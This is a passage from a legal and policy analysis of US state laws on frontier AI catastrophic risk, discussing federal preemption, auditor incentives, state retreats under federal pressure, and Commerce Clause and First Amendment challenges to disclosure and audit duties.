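Developers could still face tougher scrutiny under a federal ceiling than under Illinois law. Bullock predicts a race to the bottom among auditors under SB 315, because developers choose and pay them and the state has no power to write detailed rules. A strict auditor may lose the client the following year. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Federal officials could license auditors and revoke the licences of lax ones. Whether they did would depend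 on the administration, and under a ceiling Illinois could not step in if they did not.

A federal floor would let Illinois apply its own law where that law is more protective, but a court would have to decide which law is. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while the June draft gave them 15 days. However, the June draft counted the theft of model weights as an incident even if it injured no one, and Illinois does not. Since neither law is stricter in every respect, the court would have to choose whether to compare them clause by clause or as a whole.

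The answer could also differ between companies. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because the company's spending is below $1 billion. The Illinois duty is therefore more protective for this company. For the largest developers, the federal check would go further, and one audit might satisfy both governments.

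### States that held back

Utah is the clearest case of federal pressure stopping a bill on catastrophic risk. Fiefia's HB 286 combined duties on frontier models with child protection. According to Broadband Breakfast, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 to oppose the bill, which then failed in the Senate.

The White House's March framework would let states protect children but not regulate AI development, which suggests that the White House objected mainly to the half of Utah's bill about frontier models. The industry also opposed the bill, so the White House's letter may not have been the only reason it failed. There is little sign that Utah's senators feared losing AI developers.

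Florida is a much less informative case because the bill at issue there was not about catastrophic risk. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an "AI bill of rights" that dealt with matters such as children's use of chatbots. The bill stalled in the state House in the regular 2026 session. House leaders seemed to prefer leaving AI to the federal government, so federal pressure may have helped stall it.

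Colorado narrowed its law, which was about discrimination, only partly because of the federal lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law's effect on innovation when he signed it in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order. Competition for business may explain Colorado's retreat better than Utah's.

Other states went ahead. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement despite a warning from the administration. Federal pressure seems to have worked best on a Republican legislature that did not want a public fight with a Republican president, although the evidence is a single bill. The pressure cannot explain the largest retreat, Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which came more than a year before the order.

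### The Commerce Clause objection

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. According to Bullock, courts used it to strike down state regulation of interstate electricity sales, and Congress responded in 1935 by giving a federal agency the job of regulating those sales.

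Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the fullest case for using this rule against state AI laws. It argues that the market for AI models is national, so Congress should govern how companies build them and states should police harmful uses within their borders. It relies partly on a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The firm argues that rules on model development put most of their costs on developers and customers in other states, and burden start-ups most.

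In the Colorado case, xAI also objected that the state's law applied to any AI system that affected even one resident, wherever the company had built it.

The Supreme Court weakened both arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The justices agreed that practical effects outside the state do not automatically make a law invalid. They also voted five to four to reject the claim that this law placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce. Companies that choose to sell in a state must normally follow its laws.

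California's victory in the pork case was narrow. The five justices in the majority disagreed about why the claim failed, and six of the nine still accepted that a court can strike down an even-handed law because of the burden it places on interstate commerce. A developer with good evidence of high costs could therefore bring a similar claim. It could also point out that farmers can keep some pigs in larger pens for Californian customers, while training a separate model for one state would be expensive.

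That difference matters little for a duty to publish a document. A safety framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and the revenue threshold resolves most of the complaint about start-ups. The Commerce Clause most clearly forbids states from protecting local companies against outsiders, and these laws don't appear to do that. California's law falls mainly on companies based in California, and Illinois has no large frontier developer to favour.

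The Commerce Clause objection gets stronger as states demand more of developers. If a state made developers retrain a model or delay its release nationwide, a court would have to weigh a much larger burden on interstate commerce against the safety of that state's residents. The Commerce Clause could therefore slow a race to the top even if Congress does nothing.

### The First Amendment objection

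The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies as well as individuals. In the Colorado case, xAI objected that the law's disclosure duties compelled speech and that the state was forcing it to change what its chatbot says. The objection to disclosure duties could also apply to the three catastrophic-risk laws, but the second objection does not fit them well because they do not prescribe a model's answers.

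Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A model's release date and supported languages easily fit this description. A summary of how likely the model is to help someone build a biological weapon is harder to classify because it depends on the company's judgement.

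Two 2024 rulings show the danger for California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Those assessments went to the state, not the public, so keeping a report confidential does not necessarily protect the law that requires it.

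A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. California has a good reply, because the rulings concerned opinions about which lawful speech is harmful, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages physical dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The company can honestly conclude that its model poses little risk. The state is more like a regulator asking a chemical plant for its accident plan, although courts have not settled the question.

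No developer appears to have brought this challenge against SB 53 in the law's first year. Anthropic endorsed the law, and OpenAI has endorsed similar ones. xAI has been the developer most willing to sue states, but Bullock describes its framework under SB 53 as bare-bones, so complying probably costs it less than a lawsuit would.

### How drafters protect a law

Legislators can reduce these risks in how they draft a bill. A narrow scope helps against a Commerce Clause challenge, because a law that covers a few rich companies imposes a smaller total burden. New York's territorial limit also helps, because it ties each duty to something that happens in the state, even if the effects spread further.

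Drafters can reduce the risk of a First Amendment challenge by requiring companies to disclose facts but letting them choose their own words. A law requiring a developer to report which tests it ran and what they found is legally safer than one requiring it to call its model dangerous. The exceptions for trade secrets and honest mistakes also help. But these precautions conflict with stronger safety rules. An outside evaluator's opinion that a model is unsafe may be more useful to the public than a list of tests, but a requirement to publish that opinion is easier to challenge in court.

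Drafters can also add a severability clause to ask courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. If a court struck down the Illinois audit requirement, for example, developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents. The clause works less well when one duty depends on another. If a court struck down the safety framework requirement, the auditors would have little left to check.
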